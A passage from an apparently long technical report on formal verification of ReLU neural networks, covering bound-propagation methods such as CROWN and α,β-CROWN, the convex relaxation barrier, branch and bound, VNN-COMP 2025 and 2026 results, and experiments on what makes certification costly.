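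α-CROWN therefore treats the slopes as adjustable numbers. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe it, the verifier gives each unstable ReLU its own slope α between 0 and 1 and improves all the slopes by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step adjustment used in training. Every slope in the allowed range gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any time without losing soundness. But each adjustment requires computing the bounds again, and a hundred rounds cost at least a hundred times as much as one.

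CROWN needs far more computation than IBP because its lines depend on l and u for every hidden ReLU, and tight values for these require a separate backward calculation. To bound all h units in layer k, the verifier carries an h-by-h table of coefficients back through the k − 1 layers below. Each step multiplies two h-by-h matrices, which takes about h³ multiplications, and the verifier does this once for the lower limits and once for the upper ones. The total over all layers is about L²h³ multiplications, which matches the order Zhang and colleagues give.

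CROWN takes about as much computation as L times h forward passes, where L is the number of layers and h is the number of units per layer. A network with 10 layers of 1,000 units needs the equivalent of 10,000 forward passes, and one with 100 layers of 10,000 units would need a million. Doubling the width quadruples the computation for a forward pass and multiplies CROWN's by eight. Doubling the depth doubles the computation for a forward pass and quadruples CROWN's. So although CROWN runs in polynomial time, its computation grows faster than that of running the network.

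Still, the growth is mild for a verification method. On a network with more than 10,000 neurons, CROWN took about a minute on a single processor core to certify that a range of changes to one image would not alter the network's answer. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with Reluplex, the exact verifier from 2017, which could take several hours on a network with 300 neurons and five inputs. Reluplex solved a harder problem because it found the smallest change that alters the answer, while CROWN finds only a size of change guaranteed not to alter it.

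### Why cheap bounds loosen with depth

Intervals treat every number in a layer as if it could vary independently of the others, and the resulting error compounds from layer to layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin illustrate this with the small network's hidden layer, whose weights produce x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, each of which lies between −2 and 2. Adding them gives 2·x1, which also lies between −2 and 2, but intervals give −4 to 4, twice the true width.

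If we stack more layers with the same weights and leave out the ReLUs, the true range doubles every two layers, because two layers together turn x1 and x2 into 2·x1 and 2·x2. The interval range doubles at every layer, so after 20 layers it is 1,024 times as wide as the true range. CROWN gives the exact range here because it multiplies the weights together before it considers the range of the inputs.

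CROWN also loses precision when there are ReLUs between the linear layers. The upper line for an unstable ReLU is furthest from the function at z = 0, where the gap is u·|l|/(u − l). Widening the range from [−2, 2] to [−4, 4] doubles this gap from 1 to 2. Looser limits in one layer therefore produce looser lines, which loosen the limits in the next layer. Loose limits can also make a ReLU look unstable when its input never changes sign. The verifier then has to approximate a unit it could have treated exactly, and may later split it unnecessarily.

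Computing the hidden layers' limits by IBP and using CROWN only for the output cuts the cost from about L²h³ to a few forward passes, but it can make the output limits much looser. Vorobyov and Ilyushin made a partial substitution of this kind when they divided networks between two graphics processors. They tested it on competition networks for recognising handwritten digits, with 256 units per layer. In the smallest model, they didn't have to compute any ReLU's limits this way, and the output limits matched ordinary CROWN almost exactly. The limits moved by up to 5.6 for the model labelled 256×4 and by as much as 792 for 256×6. They remained sound, but a verifier is unlikely to prove anything about a classifier from limits that are hundreds of units too wide.

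### The convex relaxation barrier

Better lines and better slopes can narrow these gaps, but only up to a point. The best relaxation of one ReLU as a function of its own input z is a triangle, formed by the upper line and the two lower conditions ReLU(z) ≥ 0 and ReLU(z) ≥ z. It is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph over the range from l to u. (A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. Verifiers prefer such sets because computers can optimise over them efficiently.)

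The small network already runs into this limit. At the input (1, 0), z1 and z2 are both 1, and the triangles allow each ReLU to output as much as 1.5. This gives an upper bound of 3 on their sum, while the network outputs 2. Adjusting the slopes cannot bring the bound below 3, since the upper lines are already as low as they can go.

Salman, Yang and colleagues showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) that a large family of fast verifiers, including CROWN, can never do better than the relaxation that uses the triangle for every ReLU. They also proved the same limit for a popular alternative that replaces the optimisation problem with its mathematical dual.

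To find out how much this matters in practice, they computed the best relaxation exactly by solving linear programs for the lower and upper limits of every hidden neuron. The experiments used more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table gives some of their results for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons that classify handwritten digits. The attack column shows the percentage of test images that the network already gets wrong or for which a search found a counterexample. The other columns show the percentage for which each method could not prove robustness.

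| Training method | Allowed change per pixel | Attack | Exact solver, up to one hour per image | Best triangle relaxation | Fast relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.1% | 13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.9% | 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| With the relaxation itself | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

In the first row, the exact solver proved robustness for at least 13% of images on which the best relaxation failed, and in the second row for at least 27%. No method in the family can prove that these images are robust. The best relaxation certifies more images than the fast one, but it takes too much computation for routine use and closes less than half of the gap between the fast relaxation and the exact solver.

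In the third row, where the training procedure itself used a relaxation, the gap almost disappeared. Salman and colleagues therefore say the barrier limits what this family can prove about a given network, but need not prevent developers from training networks that suit the family. They tested only small image classifiers, so the percentages are weak evidence about other kinds of network.

### Relaxations that look at more than one number

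A developer cannot always avoid the gap by writing the same function as a different network. Baader and colleagues proved that every network that computes the larger of two numbers, a very simple function, has this gap. The natural network for it is max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the triangle's upper line is 0.5(x − y) + 0.5, and adding y gives an upper limit of 0.5(x + y) + 0.5. This limit reaches 1.5, although the true maximum is 1.

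Their proof covers every finite ReLU network that computes this function. Near some point on the line x = y, each ReLU either never switches or switches exactly on that line. They show that the whole network can be replaced near that point by a formula with a single ReLU whose bounds are at least as tight, but even those bounds are not exact. For every convex piecewise linear function of a single input, however, they construct a network that the triangle relaxation bounds exactly.

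Most proofs don't need an exact bound, however. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that every continuous function on a bounded region has a ReLU network approximation for which even interval bounds are as close to exact as desired. The theorem is about networks built for this purpose and sets no limit on their size, so it is little help with a network that is already trained.

The other option is to change the relaxation. The triangle relaxation bounds each ReLU using only the single number z, not the separate inputs that make up z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) introduced inequalities that use those inputs, and its fast algorithm certified more than any method limited by the barrier could. In the small network, x1 is at most 1, so ReLU(x1 + x2) is at most 1 + x2 and ReLU(x1 − x2) is at most 1 − x2. Adding these bounds gives y ≤ 2, the exact maximum, without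 any splitting.

Multi-neuron relaxations go further and bound several ReLUs in a layer jointly. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, asked whether this removes the barrier if the verifier has unlimited resources. It does not. Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and two hidden values:

u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5) and u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5).

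The remaining layers compute |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|. The input (−1, −1) gives the hidden pair (2, 0), and (−1, 1) gives (0, 2). Any convex set that contains both pairs also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the output would be 0. But no input produces (1, 1), and the network's true minimum output is 1. A verifier that relaxes one layer at a time therefore cannot prove that the output is always at least 0.5, even if it bounds every layer as tightly as a convex set allows.

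Mao and colleagues extend this to relaxations that cover many layers together. Even a relaxation that covers 99% of a network's layers jointly is inexact for some networks, and its error can be arbitrarily large. Only a relaxation of the entire network is always exact, and computing it is as hard as the original problem. They call this the universal convex barrier and report that they formalised all their proofs in Lean, a computer proof checker.

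They also found two ways to recover exact answers. One is to add ReLUs that leave the function unchanged but make the relaxation exact. Their general construction requires knowing the exact bounds beforehand, so it is not a practical algorithm. The other is to combine multi-neuron relaxations with splitting the problem into cases. Under the stopping rules they analyse, the worst-case number of cases is never higher than with single-neuron relaxations, and in one example it is exponentially smaller. However, each case takes much more computation to bound, and they leave to future work whether having fewer cases makes up for this in practice.

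### Branch and bound at scale

Since no practical relaxation is always exact, a complete verifier has to split. The general procedure is the one from the worked example:

1. Compute limits on the output for the current case.
2. If they prove the property, close the case. If the verifier finds a counterexample, stop and report it.
3. Otherwise choose an unstable ReLU (or an input), split the case in two, and return to the first step for each half.

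Once a case has no unstable ReLUs left, a linear program can decide it exactly, so the procedure always finishes. With k unstable ReLUs there can be up to 2^k final cases, which is about a billion for k = 30. The actual number may be far smaller, because the limits are often tight enough to decide a case long before the verifier has split every ReLU.

A split gives the verifier new information. In the case "z1 is at least 0", only part of the input box matters, and the verifier could solve a linear program to take this into account. That would be slow to repeat for millions of cases. β-CROWN instead builds the condition into the backward calculation. Suppose the verifier wants a lower limit on a function f in the case where z is at least 0. For any number β ≥ 0,

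f(x) ≥ f(x) − β·z(x),

because the subtracted term is never negative in that case. The verifier can now minimise the right-hand side over the whole box and adjust β to make the result as high as possible. In the small network, with both ReLUs on, y equals 2·x1, which goes down to −2 on the box. Subtracting β(z1 + z2), or 2β·x1, leaves 2(1 − β)·x1. With β = 1 this is 0 everywhere, which is the true minimum for the case.

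As with α, every allowed value of β gives a sound bound. The whole calculation consists of matrix products, so a graphics processor can handle thousands of cases at once and adjust α and β together, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain.

Cutting planes tighten the relaxation itself. A cut is an extra inequality that the real network always satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate. The inequalities ReLU(z1) ≤ 1 + x2 and ReLU(z2) ≤ 1 − x2 would serve as cuts for the small network. The verifier can include each of them with a multiplier of its own, in the same way as β:

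y ≤ y + γ1(1 + x2 − ReLU(z1)) + γ2(1 − x2 − ReLU(z2)), with γ1 and γ2 at least 0.

If both multipliers are 1, the right-hand side is exactly 2, and the proof needs no cases. Finding useful cuts for a large network is difficult. A method called BICCOS derives them from the search tree. For example, if the verifier has shown that no counterexample exists with two particular ReLUs both on, it can add a cut requiring at least one of them to be off in every remaining case.

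The verifier α,β-CROWN combines all of these techniques. In the report by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, its developers say they had recently added a step that discards the parts of a case where the property already holds. They say this reduced the problem size and total running time by more than half for one type of control problem. PyRAT, another entrant, splits inputs on smaller problems and ReLUs on larger networks, which is consistent with the amount of computation input splitting requires, as described above.

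### Mixed-integer and SMT solvers

Older complete verifiers hand the problem to general-purpose software. A mixed-integer solver handles linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. It represents an unstable ReLU with output v by a switch s, which is 1 for on and 0 for off, and four inequalities:

v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ u·s, v ≤ z − l(1 − s).

If s is 1, the four inequalities force v to equal z, and if s is 0, they force v to be 0. If the solver lets s take any value between 0 and 1, they describe exactly the triangle from the convex relaxation barrier. The solver starts from this relaxation and then splits on the switches, so it is also a form of branch and bound. It differs mainly in solving a full linear program for each case, which gives tighter limits than one CROWN pass but takes much longer.

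SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers pair the logical search of a SAT solver with a separate program for arithmetic. The SAT part assigns each ReLU to be on or off, and the arithmetic part checks whether any input is consistent with those assignments. If no input is, the solver records the conflicting combination and never tries it again. Reluplex is an SMT solver. NeuralSAT, a newer verifier, also learns from conflicts in this way but detects them using relaxations of the network.

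Some verifiers combine these approaches. According to its developers, α,β-CROWN switches to a mixed-integer formulation for smaller networks, starting from limits computed by α-CROWN. Good limits help every kind of solver because they allow more ReLUs to be treated as stable, and each stable ReLU leaves one fewer switch to handle.

### The price of a definite answer

The table compares the formulas for a network with 10 dense layers of 1,000 units. The times assume 10^13 multiplications per second, which a single graphics processor can reach. For branch and bound, the table assumes that the verifier has to split all k unstable ReLUs in every combination, and that each case requires only one backward pass for a single output.

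| Step | Multiplications, about | For this network | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | Lh² | 10^7 | 1 microsecond |
| Interval bounds | 2Lh² | 2 × 10^7 | 2 microseconds |
| CROWN with all hidden-layer limits | L²h³ | 10^11 | 0.01 seconds |
| 100 rounds of slope adjustment | at least 100·L²h³ | 10^13 | 1 second |
| Branch and bound, k = 30 | 2^k·Lh² | 10^16 | 18 minutes |
| Branch and bound, k = 40 | 2^k·Lh² | 10^19 | 13 days |
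| Branch and bound, k = 50 | 2^k·Lh² | 10^22 | 36 years |

The methods in the first four rows run in polynomial time. They remain practical for much larger networks if memory allows, but they may return "unknown", and do so more often as the network gets deeper and the bounds get looser. Branch and bound can turn an "unknown" into a definite answer, but in the worst case its running time doubles with every additional unstable ReLU. A processor a thousand times faster would let the same exhaustive search handle only about ten more unstable ReLUs in the same time. Better bounds can help much more than faster hardware, because resolving a case ten splits earlier removes about a thousand cases beneath it.

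## Competition records: which networks have been verified

The longest running times in the previous section are for the worst case, and only runs on real networks show how many cases a verifier needs to check in practice. Researchers have compared verifiers on such runs every year since 2020 at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP).

### How the competition works

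Entrants submit their verifiers, and the organisers run them on rented cloud machines. As Kaulen and colleagues explain, each test (an "instance") consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as one image classifier with 100 images. The benchmark's proposer sets the time limits, which can total at most six hours, so 100 instances could have 3.6 minutes each.

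Every team chooses one of three machines that cost about the same to rent. One has 64 virtual processor cores and no graphics processor. The other two have fewer cores and a graphics processor with 16 or 24 gigabytes of memory. An unsolved instance is one that a verifier could not settle within minutes on one of these modest machines. A developer with a large budget could run the same verifier for much longer.

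A verifier earns 10 points for a correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, and loses 150 for a wrong one. It loses nothing if it runs out of time, crashes or returns "unknown". The organisers then scale the points on each benchmark so that the best verifier gets 100, and add up each verifier's scaled scores. A benchmark with 12 instances therefore counts as much as one with 1,080.

The organisers usually don't know the right answers beforehand. When two verifiers disagree, the one that reported a violation has to supply its counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it to check whether it breaks the property.

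The entrants also vote on which benchmarks to score. A benchmark joins the regular track if at least half of the entrants vote for it, and the extended track if at least one but fewer than half do.

### The results in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the organisers evaluated seven tools on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN came first. In the regular track it solved 2,575 instances, proving 1,493 and finding counterexamples for 1,082. That is about 95% of the 2,699 instances that the benchmark results in the report by Kaulen and colleagues add up to.

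That percentage depends heavily on the mix of benchmarks. One benchmark, safeNLP, supplied 1,080 of the solved instances, and its two networks have only about 4,000 parameters (weights and biases) each. Without safeNLP, the percentage falls to 92%. All 124 instances that α,β-CROWN did not solve came from image classifiers, including 71 from CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 categories.

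The organisers presented the next results in Lisbon in July 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances (94%). On CIFAR-100, the share it solved rose from 64.5% to 80%, but the two years may have used different images because a random seed selects them.

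Vibecheck came second with 3,108 solved instances. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant. It was one of five tools for which Ladner and colleagues recorded no wrong answers. AI assistance may therefore make good verifiers much easier to build, but it does not change the worst-case growth in their running time.

The 2026 competition included a deliberately simple entrant, SuperSimple. It searches for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and gives up if neither settles the property, without ever splitting the problem into cases. SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, not far short of α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but completed only 544 proofs against 1,982. These totals exaggerate the gap somewhat, because the organisers count SuperSimple as taking part in only 17 benchmarks. Both tools ran on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks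 for avoiding aircraft collisions, where SuperSimple found 38 of the 47 counterexamples and completed 54 of the 139 proofs. On these networks, finding a counterexample often takes little computation, and most of the extra computation goes into proving that none exists.

### Size and difficulty

The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on eight of the 2025 benchmarks, ordered by the size of each benchmark's largest network. The effective input dimension is the number of input values that may vary in a specification.

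| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Effective input dimension | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| CORA | Classifying small images | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 153 of 180 (85%) |
| TinyImageNet | Classifying photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 (87.5%) |
| CIFAR-100 | Classifying photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 (64.5%) |
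| NN4Sys | Databases and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 of 194 |
| TLL | Artificial test networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| cGAN | Generating and reading road images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 |
| VGG-16 | Classifying photographs | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 input values | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of the share of instances solved. VGG-16 has about 36 times as many parameters as the largest CIFAR-100 network, yet α,β-CROWN solved every VGG-16 instance and left more than a third of the CIFAR-100 instances unsolved. It also solved only 62.5% of instances in a benchmark of small vision transformers, even though these have at most 76,000 parameters.

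Some of the large networks are easier to verify than their size suggests. A TLL (two-level lattice) network naturally consists of separate computation paths. James Ferlez, who proposed the benchmark, stacked these paths into one fully connected network because many verifiers accept only that form, so many of the weights are zero. The networks also have only two inputs, so a verifier can divide the input square into ever smaller pieces. Five tools solved all 32 instances in 2025.

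The cGAN networks do much more computation, but on very few free inputs. The first half of each network takes a distance and four random numbers and generates a picture of the road with a vehicle at that distance. The second half estimates the distance from the picture. The property to verify is that this estimate stays close to the input distance. The picture has 1,024 or 4,096 pixels, but the verifier only has to cover a small range of the five input numbers. This fits the worst-case bound that Froese and colleagues found, which has the number of inputs in its exponent.

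Even so, the effective input dimension does not fully explain these results. The TinyImageNet network has three times as many inputs as the CIFAR-100 networks and a similar number of parameters, yet α,β-CROWN solved a larger share of its instances. The difficulty also depends heavily on how far each input may move, because smaller changes leave more ReLUs stable. The networks in MetaRoom, a benchmark on recognising objects in a room, have 5,376 inputs and up to 7.4 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved 99 of 100 instances. The specifications cover tiny camera movements, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre.

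Stanley Bak proposed the VGG-16 benchmark to test verifiers on a larger network, a well-known classifier for full-size photographs. Its 18 properties range from a change to a single pixel to a change to the whole image. α,β-CROWN proved 17 of them and found a counterexample to the other. nnenum solved 15, PyRAT 14 and NNV one. So verifiers can handle a network with 138 million parameters, even when every input can vary. But this result needs the same caution, because the benchmark's description does not state how large the changes are, and 17 proofs about individual photographs fall far short of proving that the classifier is reliable.

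A network can also become harder to verify without any change in its outputs. The ReluSplitter benchmark does this by rewriting existing networks so that some stable ReLUs become unstable. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 78% of the benchmark's instances, which include both original and rewritten networks.

Size has a clearer but uneven effect among networks with the same design and task. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen prepared three pairs of image classifiers, each with a standard network and a wider one, using training methods that make verification easier. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table gives the number of images on which it ran out of time.

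| Images and allowed change | Standard network | Wider network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, up to 2/255 | 658 | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, up to 8/255 | 134 | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, up to 1/255 | 236 | 401 |

CIFAR-10 is similar to CIFAR-100 but has ten categories, and a change of 1/255 is one step on the usual brightness scale for a pixel. The wider network had more than twice as many timeouts in the first row and 70% more in the third, but about the same number in the second. Kaulen argues that complete verification is becoming a major bottleneck for this kind of classifier, because better training is of limited use if the guarantees take too much computation to establish.

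### ACAS Xu since 2017

The ACAS Xu properties date from the 2017 paper that introduced Reluplex, so they allow a comparison over almost a decade. The benchmark has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers. Each network takes five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and its five outputs are scores for possible turn instructions. Researchers check four of the ten properties on all 45 networks and each of the other six on a single network, which gives 186 instances.

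According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Dividing the six hours equally among the 186 instances gives each one 116 seconds. In 2025, three tools (α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum) solved all 186 within that limit. A query that once took a day and now takes at most 116 seconds is solved at least 745 times as fast.

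Verifiers often finish well within the time limit. On the first instance in the 2025 results, nnenum took 1.4 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 8.5, most of which was startup time. The competition does not separate the effects of better algorithms and faster machines, but graphics processors cannot fully explain the short times, because nnenum ran without one.

This is impressive progress on networks that have stayed the same size, but it is harder to tell what it implies for larger ones. Speed-ups from tighter bounds could carry over much better than those from faster hardware alone, which would help little. The results for VGG-16 and the photograph classifiers suggest that some of the progress has carried over.

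### The distance to frontier models

VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition, but it is tiny by the standards of current AI. Mistral Large 4, an open-weight language model from October 2026, has about 1.05 trillion parameters, roughly 7,600 times as many as VGG-16 and about 80 million times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which a verifier needs.

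How hard a proof is depends on the property, the inputs that may vary and the number of ReLUs (or similar units) whose behaviour the verifier cannot determine. A parameter count measures none of these, so it does not show that the language model is 7,600 times as hard to verify. If a specification fixes every input, a verifier only has to run the model once, however large it is. In contrast, even for the small vision transformers, the best verifier fails on more than a third of the instances.

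The ratio can still be used to estimate the less demanding steps, storage and bound propagation. Storing 1.05 trillion parameters at two bytes each takes 2,100 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of about 88 of the graphics processors that α,β-CROWN used in the competition. By the formulas in the previous section, making a dense network 7,600 times as large would multiply CROWN's computation by about 660,000 if the network were widened, or by about 58 million if layers were added. These multipliers are only a rough guide, because neither VGG-16 nor a language model is a plain dense network, and they cover only the bounds, before any splitting.

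The competition's properties also do not resemble what people want to know about a language model. safeNLP comes closest in subject. Its networks decide, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which is then reduced to 30 numbers. A small classifier with 128 hidden units sorts the reduced list into one of two categories. The proof covers only the classifier, not the language model, and applies only to sentences whose numbers fall inside the box in the specification.

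### Who chooses the tests

The competition records are good evidence that verifiers can solve particular instances, but weaker evidence about neural networks in general. The entrants vote on the benchmarks, and they have little reason to vote for networks their tools cannot read. Some entrants also write benchmarks. In 2026 the α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 30, including CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. These benchmarks include many instances that the team's own tool could not solve, so they are not easy tests for it, but a team naturally proposes networks of the kind it has been working on.

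Proposers also adapt networks so that verifiers can handle them, and a proof about the adapted network does not carry over to the original system. For the YOLO benchmark, named after a family of networks that find and label objects in pictures, the α,β-CROWN team replaced the main part of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network and used pictures of only 52 by 52 pixels. NN4Sys is based on a database index that originally used a tree of networks, in which the first one chooses which network to run next. Verifiers could not easily handle that choice, so the proposers trained a single larger network to do the whole job.

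The percentages also depend on how instances are selected, which sometimes makes the test harder. The α,β-CROWN team removed all CIFAR-100 images for which plain CROWN could already prove the property. α,β-CROWN left 35.5% of the CIFAR-100 instances open in 2025, but for these networks it would probably fail to settle a smaller share of ordinary photographs.

Kaulen's benchmark of image classifiers was even more selective. For each of the six networks, it included seven images that α,β-CROWN had solved within 1,000 seconds and three that it had not, so the verifier was already known to be able to solve about 70% of the 60 instances. In the competition, which allowed less time per instance, α,β-CROWN solved 38 (63%). That result is useful for comparing verifiers, but it is almost no evidence of how often verification succeeds on such networks.

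Finally, the entrants are experts who can tune their tools to the benchmarks. The NNV team, for example, chooses its approach depending on the benchmark. An engineer with an unfamiliar network might do considerably worse. Ladner and colleagues suggest reducing tuning in future competitions and adding benchmarks designed to measure progress from year to year.

### Wrong answers

The competition has found many incorrect proofs, and SobolBox is the clearest case. It samples a network at many points, searches near the most promising ones for the highest and lowest outputs, and reports a property as proven if it finds no violation. This search can miss a violation, just as the grid of test points in the first section missed the spike, and SobolBox's developer openly describes its "proofs" as unsound. On safeNLP in 2025, SobolBox claimed 795 proofs. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 647 of the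 1,080 instances, so at most 433 of those claims could have been right.

Tools designed to be sound also made mistakes. In 2025, SoundnessBench consisted of 50 false properties whose counterexamples were hard to find with ordinary searches. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all 50. CORA reported 18 of the properties as proven, and NeuralSAT reported 12. Both tools received points for these answers under the scoring rules that decided the ranking.

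Similarly, on CIFAR-100, NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 instances and took first place, while α,β-CROWN received credit for 29 counterexamples. These total 219, so the organisers must have accepted contradictory answers on at least 19 instances. NNV's developers say it includes a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may partly explain the contradictions.

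Rounding makes such disputes hard to settle. Verifiers usually reason about exact numbers, but computers round at every step. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could break a property on one machine and satisfy it on another, so they scored the results a second time, accepting counterexamples that missed by at most a millionth. Wrong answers in the regular track rose from 62 to 495. SobolBox accounted for most of them, but the total for the other tools also rose, from 7 to 58. α,β-CROWN had none under either rule.

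The organisers' new rules for 2026 require a counterexample to lie exactly inside the input set. It can overturn another tool's proof only if the network's computed output breaks the property without any tolerance. Ladner and colleagues still counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. A new tool, Agate, had 955, which its developer attributes largely to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

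These checks catch a false proof only when another tool produces a counterexample. If no tool finds one, the organisers count the false proof as correct. The risk is greatest on large networks, where few tools compete and counterexamples may be hard to find. In the longer term, the organisers want to require verifiers to output a proof that a separate program can check, although very long proofs could take a lot of computation to check.

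## Controlled experiments: what makes a network cheaper or dearer to certify

The competition's benchmarks differ in their networks, properties, input ranges and time limits, so the results cannot show how much each factor adds to the difficulty. This is clearer in controlled experiments, where researchers change one factor and hold the others fixed.

### Unstable ReLUs

In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) timed a mixed-integer solver on handwritten-digit classifiers, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1. The table gives averages per image.

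| Network and training | Total ReLUs | Possibly unstable | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller convolutional, trained with a relaxation | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 seconds |
| Smaller convolutional, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 seconds |
| Larger convolutional, trained with a relaxation | 48,064 | 312 | 46 seconds |
| Fully connected, trained on adversarial examples | 400 | 55 | 3.7 seconds |
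| Fully connected, trained with a relaxation | 500 | 298 | 312 seconds |

The two smaller convolutional networks have the same architecture and differ only in their training, yet one took 39 times as long to certify as the other. The larger convolutional network has ten times as many ReLUs as the slower of these two and took a third of the time. The number of unstable ReLUs is a much better guide to certification time than the total number of ReLUs.

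It is an imperfect guide, because the network with 500 ReLUs was the slowest. Tjeng and colleagues also counted how many of the nine wrong digits the solver could rule out from consideration. The average was between three and seven for the other four networks but zero for this one, so the solver had far more left to prove.

Increasing the number of unstable ReLUs from 121 to 546 multiplies the number of possible on-off combinations by about 10^128, but the time rose only 39-fold. The solver evidently ruled out almost all of the combinations without examining them.

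Exponential growth does appear when a solver has to treat the ReLUs exactly. Using one image and a network with 500 hidden neurons, *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) varies how many ReLUs are treated exactly, with an on-off switch for each, and relaxes the rest. Solving time grew exponentially with the number of switches, apart from a flat stretch in the middle. Limiting the switches in advance also gave a much better trade-off between time and accuracy than giving every ReLU a switch and stopping the solver at a time limit.

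### Size and input range

A verifier that reasons about every rounding step can fail on a network because of its width alone. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests ESBMC, which checks a network as ordinary program code, on networks with two hidden layers that vary in width and number of inputs. Each network comes with six properties, three true and three false, for a total of 108 instances.

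ESBMC solved 16 of the instances, ten of them on the narrowest networks, which have four units per layer. On wider networks, it solved only instances where the property was false, which required finding just one counterexample. It solved only one of the instances in which the output comes closest to the limit, so a narrow margin made the problem harder at any size. Memory use rose steadily with width. These networks are much smaller than those in VNN-COMP, probably because most competition tools reason about exact numbers and ignore rounding.

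For networks that control machines, the number of inputs matters more. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) concerns networks meant to show that a machine never leaves its safe region. The number of on-off patterns to examine grew exponentially with the number of ReLUs, but the running time depended mainly on the number of inputs, which are the variables that describe the machine's state. It also depended on the number of ReLU layers, perhaps partly because the experiment used interval bounds, which loosen with depth. A verifier with tighter bounds might slow down less as layers are added.

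The permitted change to the input can have an abrupt effect. FocusBranch is a verifier for attacks that may alter a few pixels as much as they like and must leave the others alone. In an image of 784 pixels, there are 80 million ways to choose three pixels and 2.4 trillion ways to choose five. *FocusBranch* (2026) gives these results, mostly with a limit of 30 minutes per instance:

| Pixels that may change | Instances verified |
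|---|---|
| 3 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 98.8% |
| 5 | 86.6% |

The share left unresolved rose from 0.2% to 13.4% with two more pixels. The true effect may be larger, because the tests with four and five pixels left out the largest network and the one for colour photographs, whose bounds were already loose at three pixels.

### Sharing the memory between two processors

Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried to split the weights and CROWN's coefficient tables across two GPUs with two techniques that developers normally use to train large models.

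Tensor parallelism divides both the weights and the coefficient tables. On the network with 262,144 hidden units, it nearly halved peak memory, from 26.8 gigabytes on one processor to 13.5 on each of two. But in deeper networks, computing CROWN limits for the hidden ReLUs would require the processors to exchange data at every step, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval bounds there instead. This substitution loosened the limits of the 256×6 digit classifier by hundreds of units.

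The other technique, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the weights. Each processor stores half of every weight matrix. The processors assemble a full matrix just before they need it and delete it straight afterwards. Each performs the same arithmetic as a single processor would, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. The table shows the peak memory for plain networks with equally wide layers.

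| Units per layer | Layers | One processor | Each of two processors | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 4 | 3.8 GB | 2.5 GB | 34% |
| 8,192 | 4 | 14.8 GB | 9.8 GB | 34% |
| 4,096 | 8 | 16.7 GB | 10.2 GB | 39% |

Doubling the width multiplied the single-processor peak by 3.9, and doubling the depth multiplied it by 4.4.

The savings stay below half because each processor still holds complete coefficient tables. Vorobyov and Ilyushin estimate the peak for d layers of h units on P processors as

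h²(d/P + 1 + C),

where C is the number of coefficient tables in memory at once. On a single processor it is h²(d + C). For eight layers and C = 2, one processor would need 10h², two would need 7h² each, and eight would need 4h² each. However many processors the developer adds, each still needs more than 3h². The formula is only a rough guide. It leaves out several kinds of overhead, and it predicts savings of only 12 to 21% for the four-layer networks.

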